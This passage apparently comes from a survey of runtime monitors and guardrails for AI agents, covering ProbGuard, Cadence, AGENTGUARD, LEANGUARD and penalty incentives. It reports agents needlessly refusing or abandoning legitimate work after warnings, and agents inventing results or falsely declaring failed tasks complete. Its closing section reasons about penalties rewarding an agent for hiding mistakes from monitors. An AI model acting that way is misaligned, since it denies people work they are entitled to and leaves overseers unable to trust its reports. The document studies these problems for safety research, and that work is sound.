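A system can intervene early without a trained fallback. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls too low.

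It builds its model of the agent in three steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state.
2. ProbGuard goes through recorded runs and counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%.
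3. It adds a small constant to the count for every move that is physically possible, so that a rare move doesn't get a probability of zero just because it never appeared in the recordings.

While the agent works, ProbGuard finds its current state and calculates the chance that it never reaches an unsafe one. Suppose the agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it returns with probability 0.8, stays away with probability 0.1, and breaks the safety rule with probability 0.1. If returning ends the danger, its chance x of staying safe satisfies

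x = 0.8 + 0.1x

so x is about 0.89. ProbGuard intervenes if x is below a threshold θ. It would alert the agent at θ = 0.9 but stay silent at θ = 0.7.

A higher threshold θ gives earlier warnings but also more false ones. If the probabilities are accurate, an agent flagged at x = 0.89 would have stayed safe 89% of the time without intervention. On average, up to 30% of alerts could then be false at θ = 0.3, and up to 90% at θ = 0.9.

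Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured the warning times in simulated driving. The table shows five of their seven scenarios.

| Violation | Warning at θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Another collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Not stopping at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
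| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

The lowest threshold raised no false alarms, but in the red-light scenario it gave only 0.01 seconds of warning, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 10 cm. ProbGuard predicted every violation, but its detection rate of 100% does not reflect how little use some of the warnings were. In the traffic jam, no threshold helped, probably because the chosen facts did not reveal the danger any earlier.

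The driving software in these tests was not a language model, and each model of its behaviour came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. When ProbGuard added a risk alert to the agent's prompt and left the choice to the agent, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37% and the agent kept 80.4% of its original task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the alert.

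Looking further ahead can also make predictions less accurate, as Zhao and colleagues found with language-model predictors.

### Monitors that check only now and then

Some monitors catch mistakes late because they don't check every step. Checking an agent's work with a second language model is expensive, so a developer may do it only once every k steps. If the agent is equally likely to make a mistake at any step, the next check comes an average of (k − 1)/2 steps after the mistake, which is one step for k = 3 and seven for k = 15.

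Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how this delay affects coding agents in *Cadence*. They took 155 software bugs that an agent had failed to fix by itself and added a monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. The agent fixed 23.87% of them with an inspection every three steps, but only 14.19% with one every 15 steps. The interval mattered much less on 145 bugs that the agent had already fixed without help, where it fixed at least 88% at every interval.

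Cadence, a monitor, changes how often it checks an agent's work. The first check comes at step five. If the work is going well or has only small problems, Cadence lets the proposed step run, adds advice for later steps, and lengthens the interval between checks by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed step, asks for a new one, and goes back to checking every five steps.

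An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 17.00% of 300 bugs with no monitor and 42.33% with the Cadence monitor. It fixed 35.00% when every intervention was advice and 38.00% when every intervention replaced the agent's step. Advice lets a bad step run, so the agent has to clean up afterward. In a code project it usually can, because it can restore an earlier version of a file. The difference between advice and replacement would matter more for an agent that sends emails or payments.

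The longer intervals did not always help. When the monitor used the same two kinds of intervention but checked every three steps, the agent fixed 45.67% of the bugs. This was more than with Cadence, but the difference could be due to chance, and the monitor made more than twice as many inspections. In 23 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the run ended before Cadence's first inspection.

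Agents also need the skill to use the guidance they get. In 112 of those 284 failures, the agent accepted correct and timely guidance but did not fully carry it out. It ignored the guidance in only eight of the 284. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found about optional advice.

These results concern programming errors, not safety violations, and the monitor ran on GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the agent's. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the gain was only 4.67 percentage points. Some of Cadence's benefit therefore probably comes from the monitor's model being better at programming than the agent's.

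### Agents that give up after a warning

Even when an intervention is timely, an agent's room to recover depends on the type of intervention. A warning leaves every option open. A block removes the flagged action but leaves the alternatives, and a training penalty does not help with the attempt in progress. This suggests that agents should recover most easily after a warning, although they may not use the options they have.

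*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) presents a system that automatically derived 15 rules for coding agents from 461 recorded failures. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, any exception, and a safe alternative. For example, an agent fixing a bug should not change the test that exposes it, unless the task asks for a corrected test. It should fix the code and rerun the test. The rules are only warnings, because they enter the agent's context as instructions and nothing enforces them.

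Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 100 tasks mixed legitimate work with one troublesome step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing unrelated files or inventing results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share in which the agent handled everything correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

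Three reviewers then judged what difference the rules had made in each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Overall effect | What changed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Beneficial | Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| Neutral | No effect from the rules | 139 |
| Adverse | Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Adverse | Less safe, with no legitimate work lost | 6 |
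| Adverse | Less safe, and some legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules caused the loss of legitimate work in 55 runs (29 + 25 + 1), or about 18%. Dai and Wang think this happened mainly because agents abandoned feasible work after a guardrail fired. They did not count the causes of the 55 losses, but they found that agents needlessly refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work in 58 runs with the rules and in none without them, which supports their explanation.

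The rules' net effect on how much work agents finished is less certain. Agents without the rules also left a lot of work unfinished, for other reasons. They completed all the legitimate work in 49% of runs, compared with 42% for agents with the rules, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have affected their judgements.

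Agents gave up even though nothing was stopping them and each rule offered an alternative. An agent may treat a warning about one step as a reason to drop the whole task. TRIAD's message includes an instruction to revise the step and continue. Adding a similar instruction to these rules would be an easy way to test whether their wording led agents to give up.

### What a block leaves

Recovery after a block depends on whether an allowed route exists and whether the agent can find it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEANGUARD* on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Their guardrail checks every tool call against written rules, such as one requiring the customer to confirm an exchange. They counted a recovery when the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action.

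When the guardrail reported only that the call had not run, agents recovered 34 of 620 denied actions, or 5.5%. When it also included the broken rule and a hint, recovery rose to 48 of 526, or 9.1%. In both cases, more than 90% of denied actions never went ahead.

The low recovery rate overstates the failure, because some denied actions had no permitted version, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and the right response was to leave them alone. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no guardrail, 68.9% with unexplained denials and 70.9% with explained ones. The failure to recover therefore reduced task completion only slightly. A better measure of recovery would count only the denied actions that the agent could have corrected.

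Sankar and colleagues replayed the denials and searched for a small change to each call that would satisfy the rules. Only 252 of the 1,613 denials came from the details of the call, and the search found a permitted version for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88 cases, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. The agents never saw these corrections, but in 22 of the 88 cases an agent later made the same correction by itself. Agents completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. The agents that found the correction may have been more capable or had easier tasks, so giving it to every agent might help less than these figures suggest.

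In a second set of tests, the guardrail was too restrictive, allowing agents to read records but not to change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because most of them required a change. On phone company tasks, which rarely required one, success stayed at about 75%. Better explanations help an agent look for another way to do a task, but no explanation can help when the guardrail blocks every way of doing it.

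Retry limits matter here too, since an agent needs enough attempts to find the permitted route.

### Do penalties discourage agents from admitting mistakes?

Critics of penalties also worry that they teach an agent not to report or undo its mistakes.

Suppose an agent loses λ points whenever the developer learns of a mistake, and a monitor finds an unreported mistake with probability p. The agent then has an incentive to stay silent, because it loses pλ points on average if it does and the full λ if it reports the mistake. With λ = 2 and p = 0.3, it loses an average of 0.6 points by staying silent and 2 points by reporting.

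The developer could give a smaller penalty for a mistake that the agent reports. In this example, the agent scores higher by reporting a mistake if the penalty for a reported one is less than 0.6. But if cheating earns 1 point and the penalty for admitting it is 0.5, the agent does best by cheating and then confessing, so the developer also has to take back whatever the agent gained from the mistake.

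An agent also gains nothing by reversing a mistake if the penalty applies as soon as the monitor flags the action. Sootla and colleagues' safety budget is an extreme case, because an agent that has exceeded it keeps receiving the same large penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to repair the damage or even finish the task. A penalty based on the state of the system at the end of the attempt would reward repairs, but it would not suit irreversible harm, such as a leaked document.

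These are arguments about incentives, and none of the studies discussed so far tests whether agents respond to incentives in this way. The experiments on concealment come closest, but an agent could learn to hide unwanted conduct from a monitor without learning to keep quiet about honest mistakes, or the reverse.

Agents also fail to report problems when no one has mentioned a penalty. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete. Some of these agents may not have noticed that they had failed. A developer who finds that a penalised agent hides its mistakes would therefore need to know how often it did so before the penalty.

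A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give agents tasks in which they are likely to break something, along with ways to report and reverse the damage. They could train one group with no penalty, one with a fixed penalty for every discovered mistake, and one with a reduced penalty for mistakes that the agent reports or repairs. If the critics are right, agents in the fixed-penalty group should come to report and repair damage less often, even when they can tell something has gone wrong.
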